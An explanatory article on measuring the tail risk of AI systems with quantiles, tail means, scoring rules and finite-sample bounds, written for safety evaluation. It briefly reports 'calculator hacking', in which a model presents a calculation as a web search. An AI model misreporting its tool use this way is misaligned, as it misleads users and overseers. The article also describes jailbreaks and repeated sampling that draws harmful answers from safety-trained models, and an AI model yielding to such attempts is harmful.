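# Quantile predictions for estimating the tail risk of AI system behaviour

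## Why the tail matters and what a quantile says about it

Tail risk is the risk from a system's rarest and worst behaviour. For an AI system that serves the public, this includes failures so infrequent that a developer may never see one in testing, though some user eventually will. Developers can measure the tail with a quantile, such as the 99th percentile of some measure of harm. This is the value that 99% of cases stay below, so about one case in a hundred is that bad or worse. A quantile prediction is an estimate of such a value for cases nobody has seen yet. A developer can get one by measuring the system's outputs on a small scale and extrapolating, or by asking human experts or language models for a judgement. Language models are programs that generate text in response to an input (the prompt).

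Tests can miss a rare failure that is likely to occur once a system handles many more requests. Suppose each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure. A developer who runs 1,000 tests will see no failure 99.9% of the time, because $(1-10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.999$. Over a million requests, the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%. The average number of failures in a million requests is one, but 37% of such runs contain no failure, 37% contain one and 26% contain two or more.

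A million requests is a small number for a widely used AI system. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,600 times a day. That count is now old. ChatGPT had 700 million users in July 2025, and a year later OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Evaluation sets typically hold only hundreds to thousands of prompts, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's summary of that paper for general readers, also titled *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, which might fail in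 thousands of test attempts and still work after a million attempts in real use.

Bigger and more realistic tests help up to a point. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a candidate model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. One behaviour they tracked was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Its measured rate in GPT-5.4's production traffic was 35.2 per 100,000. That is common by the standards of this subject, but a random sample of 1,000 conversations would still miss it 70% of the time. For uncatalogued kinds of misaligned behaviour, the researchers set their detection threshold in advance at about 3 in 100,000.

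OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives one in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate at which a behaviour can be measured. A failure occurring at that rate across all consumer traffic in June 2025 would have happened about 13,000 times a day. The announcement also states that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million-sample run; the chance is about 10%.

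### Quantiles and their relatives, on invented numbers

Suppose a judge (the classifier or language model that assesses outputs) gives each output a severity score, with 0 for harmless and no upper limit. It scores 1,000 outputs from each of two systems. The table shows how many outputs received each score.

| Severity score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 280 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
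| System B | 700 | 200 | 80 | 0 | 18 | 2 |

Each row is a distribution, showing how often each score occurs. Both rows have an average score of 2.0, so a report that gave only averages would rate the systems equally. Someone who tried each a few times would probably prefer System B, which is entirely harmless 70% of the time.

To find a quantile, sort the outputs from mildest to worst and walk up the list until the stated share lies behind you. More exactly, if $F(x)$ is the share of outputs that score $x$ or lower, the quantile at level $p$ is the smallest score at which that share reaches $p$:

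$$F^{-1}(p) = \inf\{x : F(x) \ge p\}.$$

The exact wording matters only when many outputs have the same score, as they do here. The 95th percentile is 4 for both systems, but the 99th is 10 for System A and 60 for System B. System B's severe outputs all lie in its worst 2%, so even the 95th percentile is too low to reflect them.

The survival function, $S(x) = 1 - F(x)$, gives the share of outputs that score above $x$. It holds the same information as the quantile function, which takes a share and gives a score. At a score of 50, the survival function is 0 for System A and 2% for System B. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They score a model's reply for its length or for how badly it repeats itself, then estimate the probability that the score reaches or passes a chosen threshold (the exceedance probability).

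The maximum is the worst score in the sample, here 10 and 100. It is easy to understand but awkward to use, because it depends on the sample size. Another 1,000 outputs from System B could raise the maximum but never lower it. An estimate of the 99th percentile, by contrast, becomes more stable as the sample grows.

A quantile also doesn't show how bad the outcomes beyond it are. The tail mean measures this by averaging the outcomes past a chosen quantile. In finance, the tail mean is called conditional value at risk or expected shortfall, and the quantile is called value at risk. The worst 1% of System A is ten outputs that all score 10, so its tail mean is 10. The worst 1% of System B is two outputs that score 100 and eight that score 60, so its tail mean is 68.

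All of these except the survival function and the maximum belong to one family, which *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats as weighted averages of quantiles. The ordinary mean weights every quantile level equally, a single quantile puts all the weight on one level, and the tail mean spreads the weight evenly over the levels above a cut-off. The paper's motive, which the table also illustrates, is that most generated text is unremarkable, so an average over all of it reveals little about harm that appears only in the tail.

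### Which prompt arrives, and which output comes back

A language model's behaviour varies for two reasons. Users send different prompts, and the same prompt can yield different outputs because the model normally picks each next piece of text at random, according to probabilities it has computed. For example, a model might refuse the same dangerous request 9,999 times and give a useful answer once.

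Researchers can remove either source of variation. Eshra and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the likeliest next piece of text, so each prompt gives one fixed reply and only the prompts vary. They generate those prompts artificially, using the vocabulary of a second model, and their estimates change substantially when they change that second model. A tail probability therefore describes a system's behaviour on a stated population of prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating their figures as rates in real deployment.

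Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do the reverse. They hold the prompt fixed and ask how often the model's random choices lead to a harmful output. That probability is the per-prompt risk (Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability). For a prompt $x$ and a behaviour $B$,

$$p(x) = \Pr[\,\text{an output sampled for } x \text{ shows } B\,].$$

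The per-prompt risk is a number between 0 and 1, so it can distinguish between prompts that get the same result on a pass-or-fail test of a single output. Two prompts that both pass can have risks of one in a hundred and one in a billion. This makes the per-prompt risk especially useful for rare failures, because it measures how likely the model was to behave badly even on prompts where it behaved well.

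Every prompt in a deployment has its own per-prompt risk, so these risks also form a distribution with quantiles. The highest per-prompt risk in a deployment is the worst-query risk. Jones and colleagues use the 99th percentile as a guide to the worst-query risk among 100 prompts, and the 99.99th for 10,000. This guide is rough, because if 10,000 prompts arrive at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one exceeds the 99.99th percentile. A developer who wants a level that the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will exceed only 5% of the time needs about the 99.9995th percentile, and must usually extrapolate to it from a much smaller evaluation.

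The aggregate risk answers a plainer question, whether anything will go wrong at all. It is the probability that at least one output in the whole deployment shows the behaviour. With one output for each of $n$ prompts,

$$\text{aggregate risk} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr).$$

The aggregate risk can be large even when the worst-query risk is tiny. If one prompt in a deployment of 10,000 has a risk of 50% and the others have none, both risks are 50%, and blocking that prompt removes the problem. If every prompt instead has a risk of 0.01%, that is also the worst-query risk, but the aggregate risk is 63%, and blocking any single prompt barely reduces it.

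### What 10,000 samples per query turned up

To measure how much a one-shot test misses in practice, Angell and colleagues sent five models trained to be safe 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful questions that a safe model should refuse. They used no jailbreaks. For each request, they collected one greedy output and then 10,000 random samples at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The benchmark's judge scored every output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

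| Model | Queries with a harmful output, one greedy output each | Queries with at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The percentages rise by a factor of 6 to 60. A query whose per-prompt risk is one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted in the right-hand column, so that column shows roughly what share of queries have a risk of about that size or higher. For Llama-3.1-8B, most of the benchmark's queries do, although the model looked safe on all but 1.6% of them.

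The ranking of the models can also change. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on the greedy test. Under repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per query. Someone choosing between them based on a few samples per query would pick Llama-3.1-8B, which has the worse tail.

I would not rely on the exact percentages, because a count of queries with at least one harmful output in 10,000 is very sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, 63% of queries whose outputs were all harmless would still land in the right-hand column. Olmo-3-7B's low figure of 17.9% is some reassurance. If false alarms were equally common for every model, a rate much above one in 50,000 would have pushed that figure higher. The results are also limited to open-weight models answering without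 intermediate reasoning, and to requests that are harmful by design. The experiment shows that refusals can be probabilistic, but it doesn't measure how often they fail in ordinary traffic.

### Variation and uncertainty

So far, every quantile has described variation in behaviour from case to case. People also use quantiles, written the same way, to express uncertainty about a number that is fixed but unknown.

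Suppose the 99.99th percentile of a system's per-prompt risk is 0.02. Then one prompt in 10,000 has at least a 2% chance of drawing out the behaviour, which is a fact about the system and its prompts. Now suppose an expert gives one in 10,000 as her 95th percentile for the system's overall failure rate. The system has only one overall rate, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that it is higher than one in 10,000. Her answer does not imply that 95% of requests are safe, or that 5% are riskier than the rest. Another expert with better information could give a different figure for the same system.

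More testing narrows the uncertainty about each prompt's risk but doesn't change how much risk varies between prompts. Angell and colleagues mention a per-prompt risk estimated at 0.001 from 10,000 samples, which means ten harmful outputs. The standard 95% confidence interval around that estimate runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. (The paper prints an upper end of 0.00018, evidently a slip, since that is below the estimate.) A hundred times as many samples would make the interval about ten times narrower.

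A percentile and a confidence level can apply to the same quantity, and in practice they usually do. A developer might be 90% confident that the 99.99th percentile of per-prompt risk lies between 0.005 and 0.08. The percentile is a position in the ranking of prompts by risk, while the 90% is how sure the developer is of that range. Without the confidence level, readers can mistake a guess about the tail for a measurement.

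### Choosing between a quantile, a tail mean and the worst case

A high quantile is the right target when the decision depends on whether cases cross a threshold and some stated share of crossings is tolerable. For example, an operator who cuts off replies at a fixed length wants to know what length 99.9% of them stay under. How much longer the others would have run does not matter, because the operator cuts them all off at the same point.

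The tail mean is the better measure when damage keeps growing past a threshold. If System B's two worst outputs had scored 1,000 instead of 100, its 99th percentile would still be 60, but its tail mean would be 248 instead of 68. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023), a framework for choosing the instructions given to a model, lets a developer pick a measure of loss, such as the mean, a quantile or the tail mean, and keep only the candidate instructions that hold it to an acceptable level. With the table's original scores, a limit of 3 on the mean would admit both systems, but a limit of 20 on the tail mean would admit only System A. The tail mean is harder to estimate than the quantile where the tail begins, because it depends most on the outcomes that testers have seen least often.

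Neither is enough when a single failure would be catastrophic. Jones and colleagues consider this case when they forecast whether a model will give out instructions for making dangerous chemicals. At the message volume of June 2025, about 260,000 prompts a day would fall beyond the 99.99th percentile. If no share of failures is tolerable, the relevant figure is the aggregate risk over the whole life of the deployment. Even that figure assumes that prompts follow the same distribution as in the evaluation. An attacker who can search for the worst prompt and send it repeatedly breaks this assumption, so the relevant figure becomes the highest risk of any possible prompt, however rarely ordinary users would write it.

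## Scoring and testing quantile predictions

One outcome can't show whether a quantile prediction was good. Suppose a forecaster gives 40 as her 95th percentile for the number of incidents next month, and 46 occur. Her estimate may have been too low, or this may be one of the 5% of months in which she expected more than 40. Judging her takes many predictions and a scoring method suited to the quantile she was asked to predict.

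*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a score can favour a poorly informed forecaster when it doesn't match the quantity being forecast. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price with three forecasters. One knew the process behind the price and gave its true expected value each day, one always said 5, and one always said 0.05. The well-informed forecaster easily had the lowest squared error, but the constant 0.05 had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the constant 5 had the lowest error relative to the forecast. The rankings differ because each measure is minimised by a different forecast. For example, the mean minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error.

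### The pinball loss

The pinball loss is the measure whose best answer is a quantile. For a prediction $q$ of the quantile at level $p$, and an outcome $y$, it is

$$L_p(q,y) = \begin{cases} p\,(y-q) & \text{if } y > q,\\ (1-p)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y \le q. \end{cases}$$

At the 95% level, the penalty is 0.95 for a prediction one unit too low and 0.05 for a prediction one unit too high. Because underestimating is penalised 19 times as heavily, the forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when she predicts a value that she expects only 5% of outcomes to exceed.

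To find the balance point, raise $q$ by a small amount $\delta$. If the outcome lies above $q$, which has probability $1-F(q)$, the loss falls by $p\delta$. If it lies below, the loss rises by $(1-p)\delta$. The expected change is

$$\bigl[(1-p)F(q) - p\,(1-F(q))\bigr]\delta = \bigl[F(q)-p\bigr]\delta.$$

Raising the prediction therefore reduces the expected loss while $F(q)$ is below $p$ and increases it once $F(q)$ is above $p$, so the expected loss is lowest at the true quantile, where $F(q)=p$. In the incident example, suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of more than 30 incidents. Raising her answer from 30 to 31 reduces her expected loss by 0.95 × 10% = 0.095 and adds 0.05 × 90% = 0.045, so she should raise it. At 40, where she sees a 5% chance of more, the reduction and the addition are both 0.0475.

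The same thing happens with System B, the invented system whose 1,000 outputs mostly scored 0 but included eighteen scores of 60 and two of 100. At the 99% level, predicting 10 gives an average pinball loss of 1.16, predicting 100 gives 0.98, and predicting the true 99th percentile, 60, gives 0.66.

When failure rates are very small, the pinball loss should be computed on the logarithms of the prediction and the outcome, because the raw loss barely penalizes large relative errors. Suppose a forecaster's 95th percentile for a failure rate is one in a million and the rate turns out to be one in 10,000. Her prediction was too low by a factor of 100, yet her pinball loss is only about 0.00009. Another forecaster, whose 95th percentile is 9.9% when the rate is 10%, has a loss ten times as large for a trivial error. With base-10 logarithms, the first forecaster's loss is 1.9 and the second's is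 about 0.004. Gneiting shows that reporting the true quantile still minimizes the expected pinball loss after any increasing transformation, because such a transformation leaves the order of outcomes unchanged.

### From one quantile to a whole distribution

Forecasters often give an interval instead of a single quantile. A central 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The interval score, which carries the name of the statistician Robert Winkler, charges for the interval's width and adds a penalty for a miss. If the interval $[l,u]$ is meant to leave out a share $a$ of outcomes, half on each side, the score is

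$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{a}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{a}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

For a 90% interval, $a$ is 0.1, and each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20 to the score. An interval from 10 to 50 scores 40 if the outcome falls inside it and 100 if the outcome is 53. The interval score equals the sum of the pinball losses of the two endpoints, at levels 0.05 and 0.95, multiplied by $2/a$. For the outcome of 53, those losses are 2.15 and 2.85, and 20 times their sum is 100.

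Scoring every quantile level at once gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is twice the average pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = 2\int_0^1 L_p\bigl(F^{-1}(p),y\bigr)\,dp = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2dz.$$

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir et al., 2015) uses the second form of the CRPS. At each threshold $z$, this form squares the difference between the forecast probability that the outcome will be no higher than $z$ and the result, which is 1 if the outcome was no higher than $z$ and 0 if it was higher. The CRPS summarises a whole forecast well but is a poor guide to its tail, because only 1% of the quantile levels lie above 0.99.

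### Calibration and sharpness

A set of quantile predictions is calibrated if outcomes fall below each predicted quantile as often as stated. For example, outcomes should exceed the predicted 95th percentiles 5% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the predicted distributions are. It depends on the forecasts alone, so anyone can measure it before the outcomes are known.

A forecaster can easily fake calibration. If she gives an absurdly high 95th percentile for nineteen questions out of twenty and an absurdly low one for the twentieth, her coverage will be exactly 95% but her predictions will be useless. Sharpness isn't enough on its own either, because a narrow interval can be in the wrong place.

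An honest, calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Lerch and colleagues simulated outcomes with a predictable part and a random part, which accounted for two-thirds of the variance. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part each time, while an "unconditional" forecaster ignored it and always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes. Both were calibrated, but the perfect forecaster had an average CRPS of 0.46 and the unconditional one 0.57 (lower is better). An AI developer would resemble the unconditional forecaster if it predicted the same range of failure rates for each new model, based on all earlier models. The range might contain the right share of outcomes over the years without indicating that a particular release was dangerous.

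The pinball loss, the interval score and the CRPS reward calibration and sharpness together, so they are suitable for ranking forecasters. A separate coverage check is still useful because it shows which way the predictions are wrong.

### How many questions a coverage check needs

A short record provides very little evidence about whether a high quantile is calibrated. If a forecaster's 95th percentiles are perfectly calibrated, the chance that no outcome exceeds them in 20 independent questions is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If the true coverage is only 90%, the chance is still 12%. A record with no exceedances suggests that the predictions are too cautious only once it reaches 59 questions, when the chance of such a record under 95% coverage falls below 5%.

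The number of predictions needed for a test grows quickly further into the tail. Suppose a forecaster states 99th percentiles and a developer wants to know whether the true coverage is 99% or only 97%. The difference matters because at 97% coverage, outcomes exceed the stated percentile three times as often. The developer counts these misses and rejects the forecaster if there are too many, choosing the cut-off so that a forecaster with true 99% coverage is rejected at most 5% of the time.

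| Resolved questions | Misses needed to reject | Chance of rejecting a forecaster with 99% coverage | Chance of rejecting one with 97% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% | 35% |
| 262 | 6 | 5.0% | 80% |
| 500 | 10 | 3.1% | 93% |

About 260 resolved questions give an 80% chance of detecting that predictions meant to have 99% coverage have only 97%. The chance of detection depends on the expected number of misses, which here is about 2.6 at 99% coverage and 7.9 at 97%. Telling 99.99% coverage from 99.97% with the same reliability therefore takes a hundred times as many cases, about 26,000. A developer can collect that many by sampling a model's outputs, but not by putting questions to a panel of experts.

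These figures assume that misses are independent. If 50 of the questions concern the same model and one unforeseen weakness raises the answers to all of them, the record provides much less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

### Why a tail mean needs its quantile

The tail mean, the average outcome beyond a chosen quantile, is harder to score than the quantile itself. Statisticians call a property of a distribution elicitable if some loss function is lowest on average only when the true value is reported. The pinball loss does this for quantiles, but Gneiting proved that no loss function does it for the tail mean.

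No loss function can make the true tail mean the best report for every system. Suppose one system always scores 10, so the mean of its worst 10% of outputs is 10. Another scores 0 in 95% of cases and 20 in the other 5%, so its worst 10% is half 20s and half 0s, and its tail mean is also 10. If a loss function rewarded the true tail mean, 10 would be the best report for each system. If a coin toss decides which system handles each request, the expected loss of any report on the mixed traffic is the average of its expected losses on the two systems, so 10 would have to be the best report here too. But the worst 10% of the mixed traffic is one-quarter 20s and three-quarters 10s, so its tail mean is 12.5. Quantiles avoid this contradiction, because if 5% of outputs exceed 40 in both systems, 5% exceed 40 in any mixture of them.

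As a result, according to *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014), comparing forecasting errors can't establish which of two tail-mean forecasts is better, whatever error function the evaluator picks. A developer also can't train a model to predict tail means by minimising a single loss, the way quantile regression minimises the pinball loss to predict quantiles. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) attributes the lack of such a method to the same cause.

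The way out is to ask for two numbers. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that a quantile and the tail mean beyond it are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions. The pinball loss helps to explain why they belong together. For any distribution with a finite mean,

$$\text{tail mean} = \text{mean} + \frac{\text{lowest expected pinball loss}}{1-p}.$$

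For System B at the 99% level, this is 2 + 0.66/0.01 = 68, the tail mean found earlier by averaging its ten worst outputs. The quantile is the prediction at which the expected loss is lowest, and the tail mean depends on how low the loss gets there. That suggests a loss for the pair. When tail means are positive, one that works for a reported quantile $q$ and tail mean $e$ is

$$S(q,e;y) = \ln e + \frac{1}{e}\left(q + \frac{\max(y-q,\,0)}{1-p}\right).$$

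For any $e$, the expected value of the bracket is lowest when $q$ is the true quantile, where it equals the true tail mean, $m$. The remaining expression, $\ln e + m/e$, is lowest at $e = m$. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score only by reporting both numbers truthfully. However, the score ranks pairs, so it doesn't show whose tail mean was better when the quantiles also differ.

Forecasters can predict the quantile first and then the average beyond it, as *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) suggests. A simpler substitute for that average is the median of the tail, which *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) calls median shortfall. The median of the worst 1% is the 99.5th percentile, so forecasters can score it with the ordinary pinball loss. But like any other quantile, it doesn't reflect how severe the outcomes beyond it are.

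### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues note that people tend to judge forecasts only after something extreme has happened, and they show that this rewards the wrong forecasters. One of their examples is the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter after the earthquake, and the scientists won their final appeal in 2015.

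The simulation includes a third forecaster, the "extremist", who always shifts the perfect forecast up by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. The table gives average scores, and lower scores are better. Extreme outcomes are those above 1.64, the 95th percentile.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, extreme outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
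| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all outcomes, but beats the perfect forecaster when only extreme outcomes are counted. If evaluators discard every outcome below a threshold, the best strategy is to predict as though the threshold will certainly be crossed. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that nobody checks the forecast when nothing happens, so forecasters aren't penalised for exaggerating. An AI developer who reviews risk predictions only after an incident will likewise be most impressed by whoever called every release dangerous.

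Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing the thresholds in advance and scoring every case against them, including the uneventful ones. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by restricting the integral in the CRPS to values of $z$ above 1.64. The extremist then gets a worse score for every false alarm and ranks last again. Evaluators can also legitimately select cases by what the forecaster predicted, for example by checking all the releases she rated as high risk.

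But weighting the score towards the tail can make it harder to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. In the table, the tail-weighted score barely separates the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one. In another experiment, Lerch and colleagues tested whether different scores could distinguish a correct forecast from one with tails that were too heavy. For thresholds far out in the tail, tail-weighted scores detected the error much less often than an ordinary logarithmic score, which uses the whole distribution.

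### Calibration in the tail

Scoring every case removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't guarantee that a forecast's tail is accurate. A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that, for any proper score, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) build on this proof and show that combining several scores doesn't help. They propose checking the tail directly, using two conditions that should hold more closely as a threshold $t$ rises.

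One condition concerns occurrence. Over many forecasts $F_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the number of outcomes above the threshold should match the number that the forecasts implied:

$$\frac{\#\{i : y_i > t\}}{\sum_i \bigl(1-F_i(t)\bigr)} \to 1.$$

The other concerns severity. For each outcome above the threshold, compute

$$z_i = \frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)},$$

the share of the forecast's own tail beyond $t$ that lies below the outcome. These values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the extreme outcomes are worse than the forecasts allowed for. Both conditions are necessary in general. A forecaster who halves every tail probability can pass the severity check while expecting half as many extreme events as occur, and one who gets the frequency right on average can still misjudge how bad the events will be. If the forecaster gives one fixed distribution for every case,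 Allen and colleagues prove that the occurrence condition is enough. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) takes the same two conditions into the training of forecast models.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense and still badly misjudge tail probabilities. The following example rescales one from Allen and colleagues. Outcomes are spread evenly between 100 and 200. The forecaster tosses a coin each time and predicts either an even spread from 0 to 200 or an even spread from 100 to 300. Her 95th percentile is therefore 190 or 290. Outcomes exceed it 10% of the time when it is 190 and never when it is 290, so the overall rate is exactly 5%. The overall rate is also correct at every other quantile level. But outcomes exceed 190 in 10% of all cases, while her forecasts give this a probability of either 5% or 55%, an average of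 30%. She also gives an average probability of 25% to outcomes above 200, which never occur.

The opposite error, a tail that is too thin, is more dangerous, and Allen and colleagues found it in real weather forecasts. They compared methods of predicting the next day's rainfall at 112 European stations, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and measurements. Two of the methods differed only in that one assumed a thin-tailed logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail. The logistic version badly underestimated heavy rain, but a standard comparison would have favoured it because it scored about 1% better on the CRPS.

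The heavier-tailed version performed much better than the logistic version. Formal tests of occurrence and severity decisively rejected the logistic version at thresholds of 10 and 15 mm. The tests also showed some problems with the heavier-tailed version, including in its severity forecasts at 5 and 10 mm. They probably overstate the evidence against both versions, because they treat all the measurements as independent, which is doubtful when one storm can bring rain to many stations.

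A higher threshold is closer to the tail that matters but leaves fewer cases to check. In the rainfall data, 15 mm is roughly the 99.5th percentile, and about 400 cases exceed it. In a set of 1,000 test prompts, about five would exceed a threshold at the same percentile.

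## What a finite test can guarantee

A developer preparing a release can't wait for the long record that a coverage check needs, and has only one test of the new system. Some facts about the tail follow from that test alone, whatever the tail's shape, if the test inputs are independent random draws from the same population as the deployment inputs.

### Zero failures, and a few

Suppose a system passes all $n$ tests. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

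$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is a rounding of $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. With 95% confidence, a thousand tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies this bound to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs to test 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm. The 95% confidence means that if many auditors used this method, at most 5% would get a bound below the true rate.

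The developer must fix the number of tests in advance. A system that fails once per 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of passing all of 2,995 tests. If she discards each batch that contains a failure and starts again, she has a 51% chance of getting a batch with no failures within 14 attempts. The tests must also be independent. If she makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 originals, and all versions of an original pass or fail together, she has effectively run 30 tests, and the bound on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

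When some tests fail, the same reasoning gives the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the failure rate at which seeing $x$ failures or fewer would have a probability of 5%. Software computes it as a quantile of a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = \text{Beta}^{-1}(0.95;\; x+1,\; n-x).$$

| Failures in 10,000 tests | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
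|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.010% | 0.047% |
| 5 | 0.050% | 0.105% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.18% |

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes a short proof that the bound falls below the true failure rate only when the test produces so few failures that the true rate would give such a result less than 5% of the time. *RubricWorld* (2026) uses the bound to vet edits to the scoring rubric of a language-model grader, accepting an edit only if the upper bound on the rate of regressions is within a set limit.

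A lower bound is much harder to get. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower bound is zero whenever no harmful output appears in the sample. A test with no failures therefore can't distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails rarely.

### From failure rates to quantiles

The same arithmetic gives a bound on a quantile when the judge assigns scores instead of passes and failures. For the largest of $n$ scores to lie below the quantile at level $p$, every score must lie below it, and the chance of that is at most $p^n$. The largest score is therefore a 95% upper bound on the quantile once $p^n \le 0.05$, which means

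$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}.$$

| Quantile | Samples needed, 95% confidence | Samples needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 59 | 90 |
| 99th | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9th | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99th | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 99.9999th | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Testing the 99.9th percentile takes 2,995 samples, as many as the audit of the text detector, because a score beyond that percentile counts as a failure with a rate of 0.1%. Each extra nine in the percentile multiplies the required number of samples by about ten.

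The largest score is often a very loose bound, since a single freak output can set it. With more samples, the developer can use a less extreme score. Out of 10,000 samples, about ten should lie beyond the 99.9th percentile, and there is a 97% chance that at least five do. The fifth-largest score is therefore a valid 95% bound. In general, statisticians call the $k$-th smallest score the $k$-th order statistic, and it bounds the quantile at level $p$ with 95% confidence if

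$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(n,p) \le k-1] \ge 0.95.$$

Engineers call this a one-sided tolerance limit, which is the same as a confidence limit for a quantile (NCSS software manual, *Tolerance Intervals*).

System B is the invented system whose 1,000 outputs include eighteen scores of 60 and two of 100. Its fifth-largest score is 60, so the developer can be 95% confident that the 99th percentile is no higher than 60. She can't be 95% confident that the 99.9th percentile is no higher than the top score of 100, because the largest of 1,000 scores has only a 63% chance of reaching the 99.9th percentile.

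### Bounding the whole tail at once

A tail mean averages every quantile past a cut-off, so bounding it requires bounds that hold for all of those quantiles at once. Separate 95% bounds are not enough, because the chance that at least one fails is well above 5%.

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, solve this by bounding the entire distribution. They sort the $n$ test losses and consider what share of the population lies at or below each one. These shares are unknown, but for continuous losses, the share for the $i$-th smallest loss follows a beta distribution with parameters $i$ and $n-i+1$, whatever the population looks like. They can therefore compute a lower bound $b_i$ for each share, such that all the bounds hold at once with 95% probability. If at least a share $b_i$ of the population lies at or below the $i$-th loss, then the quantile at level $b_i$ is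 no higher than that loss. Together, these results give an upper bound on every quantile, and averaging that bound over the levels past the cut-off gives an upper bound on the tail mean. For quantile levels above $b_n$, the test losses provide no upper bound, so the method uses the maximum of the scale.

The choice of floors matters most in the tail. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method lowers every observed share by the same margin, 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 samples, so it gives no useful bound for quantiles above the 96th percentile. The Berk–Jones method fits the margin to each beta distribution, which makes the margin much narrower near the top. Snell and colleagues add a truncated version that leaves out the lower quantiles and uses the whole 5% allowance on the tail.

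One comparison of the methods used an image-recognition task with losses between 0 and 1. For the tail mean, the guaranteed upper bound was 0.97 with Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 0.45 with Berk–Jones and 0.42 with the truncated version, while the actual value was about 0.21. For a single quantile chosen in advance, the order-statistic bound was 0.17 and the actual value 0.13. The best tail-mean bound was therefore twice the actual value, while the single-quantile bound was about 30% too high.

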